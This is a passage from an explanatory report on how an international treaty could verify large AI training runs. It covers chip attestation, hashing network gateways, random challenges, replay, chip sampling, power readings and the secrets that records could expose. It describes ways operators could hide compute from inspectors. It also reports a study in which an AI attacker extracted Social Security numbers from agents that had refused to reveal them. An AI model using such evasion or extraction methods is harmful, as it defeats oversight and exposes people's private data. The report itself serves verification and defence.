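Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now, but those records do not cover clusters that a company runs for itself. There, the operator's software will record whatever the operator wants. Hashing the records promptly still makes lying harder, because a laboratory that wants to pass off training as inference has to commit to the false label within the hour, before it knows which entries inspectors will pick or what a former employee will tell them. It then has to keep every later record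 consistent with the lie.

Entries would be more convincing if the chip produced them itself. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, the basic software that runs beneath the operator's own programs, log the weight snapshots. Attestation is a way to show that the right firmware is running. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the chip starts, it loads firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. The chip can then hash the firmware and sign the result with its secret key, and a checker compares this hash with that of the agreed version. Nvidia's H100 already has the main features this requires, which help protect customers' data in shared clouds.

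In one version of Shavit's design, the chip signs the hash of each snapshot and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The chip cannot resume work until the server confirms receipt, so an operator cannot quietly block the reports. Daley also wants chips to attest continuously or during training. The chips would have to reject older firmware that lacks the logging, and attest to the update well before any inspection. Otherwise, an operator could install the right version just before the inspection. Nvidia has used a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips.

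Even when attestation works, it shows only which firmware a chip has loaded, not whether every chip in the building is attesting. It also depends on the manufacturer, and in a treaty between the United States and China, each government would sometimes have to rely on chips designed by the other's companies. Shavit acknowledges that a chipmaker could collude with an operator and build in a hidden way to disable the logging.

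Ansari cites an estimate that chips that can count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had this feature. On that timeline, a programme that started at the end of 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034. Baker and colleagues note that engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and they put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion.

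Anyone with unlimited physical possession of a chip can, with enough skill, defeat its built-in protections. Shavit proposes inspecting only a sample of chips, since most such tampering causes damage that an inspector would find afterwards. Another option is to put the servers in tamper-evident enclosures, which show whether anyone has opened them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes supplementing seals with cameras, sensors or guards, because nobody can be sure what a capable government could do to a seal. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA's work provides a precedent for round-the-clock surveillance.

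Independent sensors provide another check. If the firmware reports that a rack of chips was idle while a separate meter shows it drawing full power, one of them is wrong. Power alone is a crude guide to what the chips were doing, and Ansari found no published study of how often relying on it would raise false alarms. Software that combines power with network traffic and other measurements has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to evade detection. Ansari concludes that a treaty should use the IAEA's standard, under which anyone who cheats runs a serious risk of discovery, rather than demand tamper-proof chips.

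Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems. They can be much simpler than an AI chip, and operators can add them to existing clusters. But the verification body may still fear that the operator has doctored the device, and the operator may fear that the device is there to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design, watch its manufacture, and take apart a random sample of devices. The *System Overview* is sceptical that this would be enough for complex electronics. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic equipment for nuclear inspections that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

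### The network gateway

In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a gateway that hashes all traffic between a data center and the outside world. It does not need a processor that both sides trust, because each side can watch the other's equipment. The verification body receives only the hashes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) had already described a "digital perimeter" that would record a cluster's traffic in a similar way.

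The verification body has to rely on the device that computes the hashes, so its side supplies that device. The operator worries that the device might also send out secrets, so an optical splitter on the device's outgoing fibre divides the light into two copies of the same signal, one for each side. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the device has sent nothing else. As a further precaution, the operator relays the hashes through its own equipment before they leave. The verification body might suspect the relay of altering them, so another splitter lets its device compare what entered the relay with what came out.

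Both sides have to trust the splitters, but the simplest kind is just glass fibres fused together, with no processor inside, and either side can examine it under a microscope. The gateway also needs random numbers, which neither side would let the other choose. Each side therefore picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The *System Overview* uses a similar arrangement and keeps clocks out of the device. Both sides instead note when each hash arrives, and the verification body would notice if the hashes stopped.

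Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for data centers with 100,000 chips or more. To test whether storage would be a problem, they considered a deliberately pessimistic case in which 100,000 chips produce 200 million tokens a second and the gateway hashes each token separately. Each year, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic, and the verification body would receive about 200 petabytes of hashes. The operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. Storing the data more compactly and hashing longer stretches of traffic at a time could reduce these amounts by several orders of magnitude.

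Longer stretches take more work to check, because the operator must reproduce everything a hash covers. With one hash a month, a single check would mean repeating a month's work. To avoid this, the device could hash short stretches, combine the hashes in a hash tree, and send only the top hashes, leaving the operator to store the rest.

The equipment looks cheap. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively little for parts. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the initial cost of monitoring a data center's external links at under 0.01% of the data center's cost, or less than $500,000 for a $5 billion site.

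These are estimates for a system that still needs empirical validation. The parts are familiar, and the German stock exchange has deployed dozens of comparable devices to time-stamp trades. But Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled only about 39 megabits a second, and their bad case would require about 320 gigabits a second. They expect specialised hardware to close the gap. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, by other researchers, describes a similar design that sends all of a cluster's traffic through a device that records hashes, without requiring either side to trust the other's hardware. When a LessWrong writer explained the general approach in *If you can't trust then verify*, Cankaya asked for a reminder that it is a proposal and that many pieces need extensive work.

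The gateway also works only if the data center has no other link to the outside. Guards and sensors would have to ensure that, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. Some hidden signals could still pass through the links the gateway monitors. In the worst case they calculate, the operator of a 200,000-chip cluster could get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. They expect this gap to narrow considerably as methods of reproducing AI calculations exactly improve.

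For a warning regime, the position of the devices matters more than the leak. Cankaya and colleagues had in mind a site that answers customers' requests, where the chips' output leaves through the gateway. A training run inside one data center can continue for weeks with little outside traffic while its chips exchange enormous amounts of data. Devices on the internal cables could capture that exchange, but those cables carry far more data than the gateway, and any delay on them slows the chips. Cankaya expects operators would have to phase such devices in. Until then, the verification body would depend mainly on the operator's entries to learn what the chips were doing, and on power meters to check those entries.

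## How would a verification body check the records?

A verification body has to check that the records are accurate, meaning that declared work ran as declared, and complete, meaning that nothing large ran undeclared. Baker and colleagues divide completeness into two problems, because undeclared work could run on a cluster the body knows about or on one it doesn't. Random challenges and replay mainly test accuracy, while chip inspections and power readings mainly test completeness at known clusters. None of these methods works at an unknown cluster, which the body can find only through supply-chain records, satellite images, intelligence or whistleblowers.

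The verification body should aim most of its accuracy checks at entries marked "inference" or "other". A company that has declared a large training run has already given the warning, and has little to gain by misdescribing the run, except perhaps by understating its size. A company is more likely to lie by recording a large training run as inference.

### Random challenges

A large cluster's log has far too many entries for anyone to examine them all. The body can instead pick some at random once it holds their hashes, when the operator can no longer change them unnoticed, and demand the full records. If a fraction p of the records are false and the body challenges k of them, the chance of picking at least one false record is:

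1 − (1 − p)^k

If an operator misreports a fraction p of its records and the body challenges k records at random, the chance that it misses every false one is (1 − p)^k. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, an operator misreports 0.1% of its records, and 3,200 challenges give the body a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 challenges give the same chance with a billion records as with a million.

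A larger cluster requires more challenges, because a hidden run of a given size is a smaller share of its work. At 40% of full speed, a run of 10^25 operations would take up nearly 10% of a month's chip-hours on 100,000 H100s. If the false records made up the same share of the log, 32 challenges would give a 96% chance of picking at least one. On a million H100s, the run would take up about 1%, and the body would need about 330 challenges for the same chance, which is still manageable.

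These figures assume that each record covers about the same amount of chip time. If records vary in size, the body should be more likely to select the larger ones, as financial auditors are with large payments. The figures also assume that a challenge always exposes a false record. If it did so only half the time, the chance of detection in Cankaya and colleagues' example would fall from 96% to about 80%.

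### Replaying a sample of the work

The body can check a challenged record by having the work done again. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the operator would send the underlying data to a separate, secure facility for this. For inference, the facility would give the recorded model the recorded question and compare its answer with the recorded one. For training, it would repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the weights.

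Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could share such a facility. The verification body would supply, guard and operate the computers, so it could trust their results. The monitored party would control the space around them, block cables and radio signals, and check what people carried out. A lot of data could enter, but very little would leave, perhaps only a pass or fail result.

Replaying even a small piece of training takes a lot of computing. The declared run in the monthly accounts used 60,000 chips for 25 days. If the laboratory saved a checkpoint every hour, a facility with 1,000 similar chips would need 60 hours to repeat one hour of training. It could check 12 one-hour pieces in a month, and if a tenth of the run's records were false, it would have a 72% chance of finding a false one. With a checkpoint every five minutes, it could check 144 five-minute pieces and would almost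 certainly find one, but the laboratory would have to store twelve times as many checkpoints. Inference is much easier to sample, because the facility can repeat one request at a time.

Honest work will sometimes fail to match when replayed, because rounding differences make AI calculations hard to repeat exactly. If this happened once in 1,000 replays, an honest operator would produce about three mismatches in 3,200 challenges, the same number that Cankaya and colleagues' dishonest operator would produce on average. The body could not tell the two apart by counting mismatches. For a single mismatch to be serious evidence, replay would have to be far more exact, or the body would need a second way to examine mismatches.

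Choosing chips for the facility is also difficult. Chips of the same type as the operator's give the closest match, but if the operator's own country made them, the body may fear a hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator convert its code to run on chips from a supplier the body trusts. The alternative is to imitate the operator's chips in software, which one expert they interviewed thought would take about 10,000 times as much computing. As with training transcripts, nobody yet has a reliable test for records faked to pass a partial replay.

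Replay shows that a job is genuine and roughly how much chip time it needs. The time estimate is useful for compute accounting because it limits how many chip-hours the operator can attribute to the job. But a successful replay does not rule out other work on the same chips.

A cryptographic proof could take the place of some replays. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Proving a reply took about 72 times as much chip time as producing it normally, so proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the chip time used for inference. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took about 17 seconds on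 an ordinary processor.

Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). They would cover only part of the problem for a warning regime. FlashProve works on inference, so it cannot confirm anything about a training run, and a proof that one chip answered a customer is no evidence about the chips around it. The software also still needs checking, since the team does not promise that its paper, its formally checked protocol and its running code all match, according to Help Net Security.

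### Inspecting a sample of chips

Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for tampering. They would also check that each chip's serial number matches the one they asked for, which shows that the owner still has the chip. They would then read the hashes of the weight snapshots that the chip had saved. They could do all this at the data center or have the servers sent to a neutral site, with the storage drives removed first.

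Inspectors don't need to look at every chip, because a large run leaves snapshots on many of them and one is enough. With P for the desired chance of detection and q for the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect, s, is:

s ≥ [log(1 − P) ÷ log(1 − q)] × (T_m ÷ T)

q = (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

The other symbols are:

- H, the size of the run in operations;
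- a, the number of operations that one chip can perform in a day;
- T, the number of days that the run lasts;
- C, the total number of chips;
- f, the average number of snapshots that a chip saves per day;
- T_m, the number of days in one inspection period.

The first part of q is the smallest share of the chips that could complete the run in T days. The second part is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the inspection period. The logarithms in the formula for s come from setting 1 − (1 − q)^k equal to the desired chance of detection and solving for k, the number of picks. The last factor spreads those picks over the length of the run.

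A run of 1.27×10^26 operations among 100,000 H100s would need about 4,030 of them for a year even at full speed, or 4% of the total. At Shavit's snapshot rate, about 95% of chips will have saved a snapshot in any 30-day period, so a random chip has a 3.8% chance of holding evidence of the run. Inspectors would need to check about 60 chips a year for a 90% chance of finding such a chip. A faster run needs more chips at once, so inspectors checking five chips a month would catch it about as reliably.

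That estimate was from 2023. Shavit's worldwide estimate, also from 2023, was that inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to find a run of 10^25 operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but that number no longer looks far off. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-center chips in 2023. At that rate, its shipments from 2023 onward would have passed ten million by mid-2025, although many of those chips were slower than an H100. For a small hidden run, the number of inspections needed grows in proportion to total computing capacity, so doubling either the number of chips or their speed doubles the inspections.

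Scaled up to a million H100s, roughly the size of today's largest site, Shavit's table implies that detecting a run of 1.27×10^26 operations would take about 600 inspections a year, and detecting one of 10^25 would take about 7,700. A few inspectors could handle either workload. The threshold makes a much bigger difference worldwide, where raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would reduce the number of inspectors needed from Shavit's 232 to about 23.

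These results have several limitations. A snapshot is incriminating only if the run had already passed the threshold when the chip saved the snapshot, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold. To catch smaller runs, inspectors would have to set H lower and check more chips. Shavit also expects that some chips used for scientific work would need to be exempt. If a government could make several companies contribute to one run, inspectors would have to treat all the country's chips as a single stock.

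The largest gap is that today's chips do not save snapshots. Until they do, inspectors can confirm that a chip is where the inventory lists it, but not how it has been used. Checking locations is still useful, because if an operator had moved 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips to a secret site, about 230 random checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing.

### What power readings can exclude

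Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might seem a simple way to check how much work the chips did.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy use of the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, to test how much hidden work such readings can exclude. It reports the result as β, the largest amount of hidden work that the readings cannot exclude, divided by the most work the chip could do in the same period in its declared number format. A β of 0 would mean that the readings exclude all hidden work, while a β of 1 would mean that they cannot exclude a hidden workload as large as the chip's entire declared capacity.

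Kimpson and colleagues found a worst-case β of 1.16, even assuming that the body has confirmed the declared work and its number format by other means. β can exceed 1 because chips work faster in some formats than in others. The basic difficulty is that a given amount of energy is consistent with very different amounts of work. The energy used per operation varied about 25-fold across the formats and data they tested, and about twofold within the declared format alone.

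The 1.16 figure is an upper limit that combines the worst value of every uncertain quantity, and perhaps no real workload could reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues also demonstrated hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, in a run that used the same total energy as a run with no hidden work. So power readings would be weak evidence even if the true limit were well below 1.16.

Other checks narrow the range considerably:

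| What the body knows besides the power readings | Largest hidden work, as a share of capacity | On 100,000 chips in 30 days, if the share held |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 | 3.0×10^26 operations |
| Also, how much energy that work takes when replayed | 0.34 | 8.8×10^25 |
| Also, that any hidden work was of a type they measured | 0.071 | 1.8×10^25 |
| Also, that the chips were loaded and running throughout | 0.059 | 1.5×10^25 |

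The last column uses the cluster from the monthly accounts. It is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and did not extend the result to a whole facility. If the shares held for a whole facility, power readings with every added check would rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations within one month, but not one of 10^25. The basic readings would rule out neither.

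The lower figures may also be hard to achieve. The replay result applies only if the body knows the chip's clock speed, which affects how much energy each operation takes. No method of determining clock speed from outside is ready for use, and without one β stays near 1. The two lowest figures depend on assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chips, which a suspicious government might not accept. Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from a counter inside the chip, but an external meter would have its own errors and would pick up the power used for cooling.

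A regime could still use power readings for cruder checks, such as whether a site uses far more electricity than its declared chips could account for. Kimpson and colleagues suggest combining power with other measurements, such as the radio signals a chip gives off, which might reveal its clock speed.

### Chips that nobody registered

All these checks start from a list of known sites. Daley writes that an agreement could compel data centers to produce logs "once identified". Even perfect records from every registered site would not show whether an unregistered site existed.

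Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime is about as strong as its weakest check, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of discovery. Suppose the body has a 96% chance of finding a secret run at a registered site and a 30% chance at an unregistered one. A well-informed cheat would use the unregistered site and face a 30% chance of discovery, even if the body raised its chance at registered sites to 99%.

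The most direct way to find unregistered chips is to track chips from the factory. The body would check the location and owner of a random sample of chips at each stage, from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could also visit the chip factories. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), a factory's floor area and number of chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can make, and the body could compare that limit with the number of registered chips. Customs records and large payments to chip suppliers could reveal other discrepancies.

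The tracking would have to be very accurate. If 1% of a stock of four million H100s went missing, those 40,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about ten weeks at 40% of full speed. Shavit also warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate some of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold, and that these chips set a lower limit on the size of run that the system could reliably detect. That limit falls slowly as the old chips wear out, but rises if new ones go missing.

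Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* refers to reports that smuggled American chips may be helping China's AI development. The Chip Security Act, a bill that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2026, would make the US government require location tracking for exported advanced chips. The Senate's defense bill includes a version of it. In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 announced a voluntary scheme to track American chips cryptographically and verify who uses them (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Both plans would help Washington find American chips abroad, but Beijing would learn nothing from them about chips in the United States, and they wouldn't help either government count the chips that Chinese factories make.

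Satellites can find large buildings, cooling equipment and, with infrared cameras, waste heat. The IAEA already uses satellite images to plan inspections. Electricity supply data can point to sites whose demand has no obvious explanation. These methods work best on the largest sites, but a secret site could be smaller. The 29,000 H100s that could complete 10^26 operations in 100 days would draw about 20 megawatts before cooling, at their rated 700 watts each. That is a few percent of what the largest data centers can draw. Wasil and colleagues note that a government could also place a data center underground or beside a power plant, where its heat and electricity use would attract less attention.

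Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other government's permission. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, and the other members of a verification body may be unable to confirm its claims.

A verification body could also learn of a secret training run from the people who work on it. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Suppose each person who knew about a secret run had an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The formula for random challenges then gives a 94% chance that someone would report the run if 287 people knew about it, and a 26% chance if 30 did. In practice, decisions to report are not independent, and a government would choose staff it trusted. Automation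 could also reduce the number of people needed.

To make reporting easier, Baker and colleagues suggest confidentially showing employees some of what their employer has declared and giving them regular private meetings with inspectors. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. These rewards are less attractive to someone whose own government ordered the violation and may arrest them for revealing it.

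In the longer term, chips could be built to stop working unless they regularly receive a digital permission, which would make an unregistered site of little use. But a rival that controlled the permissions could also stop lawful training, which would turn the warning regime into a licensing system. To avoid this, Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the monitored country issues its own permissions and the verification body only observes that it has done so. This version would still require chips that a government could not secretly alter, which nobody has yet shown how to make.

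### Putting the checks together

Baker and colleagues treat their six approaches to verification as layers. They hope that each could eventually verify compliance on its own, so that verification would still work if one failed.

| Layer | At known sites | At unknown sites | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Chips that stop without permission | Not secure enough today; might require replacing millions of chips |
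| Network taps | Comparison of data traffic with declared work | Tracking chips from the factory | Can be added to existing clusters, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with replay | Comparison of measurements with declared work | Locked servers that stop without permission | Needs sensors, secure facilities and better methods of analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Reports from staff and suppliers | Ready soonest, but of unknown reliability |
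| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Inconsistent accounts | Ready soonest, but depends on whether people can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | The same, with no need for access | Already in use, but hard for others to confirm |

Several checks can together have a good chance of finding a secret site, even if each would probably miss it alone. Suppose satellite analysts have a 30% chance of finding the site, chip tracking has 40% and whistleblowers have 30%. If these chances are independent, all three miss it 29% of the time, so the chance that at least one finds it is 71%.

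An attempt to avoid one check may increase the risk of being caught by another. In Baker and colleagues' example, a government might hide a data center underwater, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees could reveal it. However, an operator could split a run between a registered site and a secret one, keeping each part below the threshold. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose making each check sensitive enough to detect half the amount that the treaty forbids.

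Random challenge and snapshot inspection, the two chip-based checks with the best statistics, depend on equipment that does not yet exist at the necessary scale. Baker and colleagues do not estimate when it will, but they expect governments to be able to evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. In early 2025, they found that most of the problems they listed were receiving little or no work.

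Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post from around August 2026, describes two hardware pilots. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a replay system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with network taps and a method for comparing answers that may not match exactly. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team that controls the test plan will try to defeat Lucid's equipment, with a commitment to publish failures as well as successes. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes Lucid's approach as software in a protected part of the chip that reports whether the chip is training or running a particular model.

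Neither company appears to have published results from its pilot by early December 2026. The most useful results would be how often replay raised false alarms and how many attacks succeeded. Success on a few racks would not show how the equipment performs on 100,000 chips, and neither pilot addresses unregistered sites.

A regime that began now would therefore have to rely mostly on inventories, site visits, satellite images, interviews and intelligence. In the 2026 review *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a self-described non-expert who writes as David (in Somerville) reaches a similar view about a treaty to pause training. Because the technical tools are not ready, such a treaty would probably require data centers to shut down, and inspectors and satellites would check that they had. A warning regime is harder to police this way because its data centers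 would stay open, and an inspector would find the chips running whether or not the operator was following the rules.

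## What secrets would the records expose?

Every check described so far lets a rival see something of a state's chips, companies and staff, so the rival can also use it to spy. "Why Arms Control Is So Rare", a 2020 article by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, centres on this problem. Before signing an agreement, a state wants to see enough to judge whether its rival will comply. In return it must accept the same scrutiny, which may reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they can't agree, even if both would be better off with an agreement.

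*Verification for International AI Governance* gives the example of Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors, partly because he feared that they would learn how his security services worked and that foreign powers would use this knowledge to attack his regime. He had some reason to fear this, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services.

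The trade-off is sometimes less severe. It would disappear if inspections could reveal only compliance, or if the rival's spies already knew everything the inspectors would see. Daley considers it worst where spying alone is not enough and inspectors must enter places where permitted and prohibited work happen side by side. A large data center fits that description well.

### Missile silos, fermenters and AI clusters

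Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in "Dual Use Deception" (2023) that the difficulty of inspecting a technology depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how far it is integrated into the civilian economy and other military work. Inspectors need a closer look when the uses are hard to distinguish, and the more integrated the technology is, the more that look exposes information unrelated to the agreement.

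Daley borrows their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology and places AI clusters somewhere between the two.

| | Can a rival tell what it is doing? | How much unrelated work would an inspector see? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Yes, largely from satellite images | Little |
| Fermenter | No, it could be making beer, vaccines or biological agents | A great deal |
| AI cluster | Its size is visible, but its work is not | A great deal |

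The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, partly because of trade secrets in the biotechnology industry. Daley adds that the negotiations also failed over biodefence and export controls.

A warning regime that covers every large training run has one advantage over a biological treaty, which is that inspectors need to know only the size of each run, not whether it is military or civilian. An inspector at a fermenter has to find out what it is making and why. Because a warning regime counts computing operations and caps nothing, it also answers part of an objection from the National Institute for Public Policy, which argues that arms control can count and cap weapons but was never designed for a general-purpose capability like AI.

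But clusters look at least as bad as fermenters on integration. A single site may serve thousands of companies, an intelligence agency and a laboratory's most valuable research, and its operator can reassign chips among them within minutes.

### What each record could give away

The inventory would show how fast a state can add computing power. If updates showed 40,000 new chips in March and 90,000 in April, a rival would know the pace of the build-up almost as it happened. A sudden slowdown could point to a shortage of power equipment or memory. Records of retired chips would reveal how often chips fail, which the United States would want to know about chips made in China.

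The inventory also shows the chips' locations. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that armed forces which consider chips crucial to their power will not want a rival to know where all the chips are, and that the information could help someone plan a cyberattack even in peacetime. The paper suggests hardware that the verification body could monitor closely but not locate.

A simpler precaution is for operators to submit a hash of each chip's location and reveal only the locations that inspectors pick. That would hide individual racks but not sites. If a country had spread 100,000 chips evenly over ten sites, the 230 random checks in the earlier example would almost certainly include chips from all ten.

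Allocation records would expose customers' identities. Replacing names with codes would help protect small customers, but a customer with 30,000 chips at one site would be easy to identify if only one company is known to rent that many there. A rival could also look for military customers by checking which codes show a rise in chip use before military exercises. If the treaty let defence customers report fewer fields, the missing fields would identify them.

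The workload record could interest competitors as much as governments. Chip-hours spent on inference are a good guide to how much business a laboratory is doing. Utilisation shows how skilful its engineers are, and a change of number format may mean they have found a cheaper way to train. Many short jobs followed by one long one suggest that the laboratory has finished experimenting and settled on a design.

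Running totals would let a rival predict when a run will end. A run on 60,000 of the chips in the monthly accounts adds about 1.5×10^25 operations a week, so a declared run of 10^26 operations would take about seven weeks. Giving governments this forecast is much of the point of a warning, but competitors could also use it to estimate roughly when to expect the company's new model. They would also learn from an entry marked "abandoned" that something went wrong.

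Logs of outages would show how reliable a country's computing is and where its bottlenecks are. For example, a saboteur who saw in the logs that one site lost power in every heatwave would know to study the substation that supplies it.

### How harmless totals become revealing

Records can expose secrets even after the sensitive fields are removed, because a rival can combine what remains with other information. Suppose a country reports a single national figure for training compute each month, and four of its five large laboratories publish their own figures. Anyone can subtract those four from the total to get the fifth. If the fifth is a defence laboratory, reporting the national total reveals a military secret.

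Even a numbering system can reveal a total that its owner wants to keep secret. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate that Germany had built 327 in August 1942. Ordinary intelligence had suggested 1,550, and German records later showed 342. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for proving which model answered a customer's request, deliberately leaves out any running count of requests, evidently to prevent this kind of inference.

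Daley expects analysts to compare compliance data with power use, satellite images, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements. An inspectorate has its own reasons to make these comparisons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the IAEA systematically collects scientific literature to help it check nuclear declarations. The methods that help a verification body find a hidden run would also help it discover other things.

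*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the timing of jobs at shared research facilities can reveal a team's strategy even when nobody can see the data or the models. Monthly totals would reveal less about timing than hourly reports, but a few years of them would still show how long a laboratory pauses between large runs.

Stored records can also become more revealing with age, and the monitored party can't take them back. A figure that reveals little in 2027 may reveal much more by 2030, after a leaked contract supplies the missing number or a better AI system finds a pattern. Daley therefore argues that the monitored party has to consider what a rival could infer with future tools as well as present ones.

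### Reporting less, or reporting later

The easiest way to protect secrets is to send less detail. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how an operator could combine a month of receipts for individual jobs into one statement, for example that a set of chips did no AI work that month. The verification body would learn this without seeing any of the jobs.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues that totals are too coarse to catch covert AI development or to enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on certain uses of a model. This matters less for a warning treaty, whose main rule is about a total.

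Rounding can hide more computation as the number of sites grows. If each site rounds its monthly figure to the nearest 10^24 operations, it can hide up to 5×10^23, a twentieth of a 10^25 threshold, but fifty sites could together hide 2.5×10^25.

Delaying the records protects secrets about the pace of experiments quite well, because a laboratory's methods soon go out of date. But the largest sites could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three days, so delaying every record by a month would defeat the purpose of the treaty. Utilisation figures and repair logs can usually arrive later, but declarations and running totals have to arrive immediately.

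Operators could also hash the full record before they remove anything from it. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes such a system for recording the actions of AI agents. Because the hash covers the original, the parties can later agree to disclose more fields and check them against the same hash. A verification body could then start with very little information and ask for more only when something looked wrong. The paper also reports that the first version of the reduced record still contained the identifier it was designed to omit.

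### Hashes and sealed facilities

In the *System Overview*, the verification body receives only signed hashes, and confidential data never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. A rival could copy encrypted data and wait years for a way to break the encryption. It could learn much less from a hash of a record with a long random number attached.

The number of hashes can still leak information. If a device sent one for every reply to a customer, a rival could count the replies. Sending one hash an hour, however busy the site is, would prevent this. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does something similar in some of its tests, padding the time each proof takes to a fixed length so that the timing reveals nothing. This adds some delay and wastes some capacity.

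If inspectors challenge a hashed record, somebody has to examine its contents, so hashing only postpones the risk of exposure for those records. Besides cryptographic proofs, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes two ways to replay the work confidentially. The monitored party could replay it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could replay it inside one that the monitored party controls.

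A replay that reports only pass or fail reveals at most one bit of information, so the 3,200 challenges in the earlier example would reveal at most 400 bytes. At 3,200 challenges a month, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 200 million years. But 20 well-chosen challenges are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, so a dishonest verifier that wrote the challenges could still learn a good deal about a model's design. Both sides therefore have to agree on the test program in advance.

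Software can be made to forget what it inspects, which Ben Harack, lead author of *Verification for International AI Governance*, sees as its great advantage over human inspectors. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a program together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Methods like this often rely on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that protects data even while the chip is processing it.

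MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a report on a pilot on Google's systems involving the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The report put the extra computing at under 5%, citing Nvidia's measurements, and said that the main expense was legal agreements and code review. Some of Google's own code remained closed to inspection, and Google's services both signed and checked the attestation. Although the institute accepted that arrangement, a rival government would not.

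Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial work but thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For state secrets, he would combine hashes with a neutral data center that both sides guard. This setup would also let the verifier keep its tests secret, which matters when tests contain dangerous knowledge or when a company could train its model to pass them if it knew them. A warning regime has less need for secret tests, because a replay only compares two results.

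More ambitiously, an AI system that both sides trust could examine the secrets and report a verdict. Scher and Thiergart think this could allow checks of complex properties, but only if AI technology develops favourably. However, *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's ordinary answers carry traces of secrets that the model has correctly refused to reveal. An AI attacker trained to extract such secrets recovered full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An AI inspector that could answer only yes or no would therefore be much safer than one that wrote reports.

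### Zero-knowledge proofs

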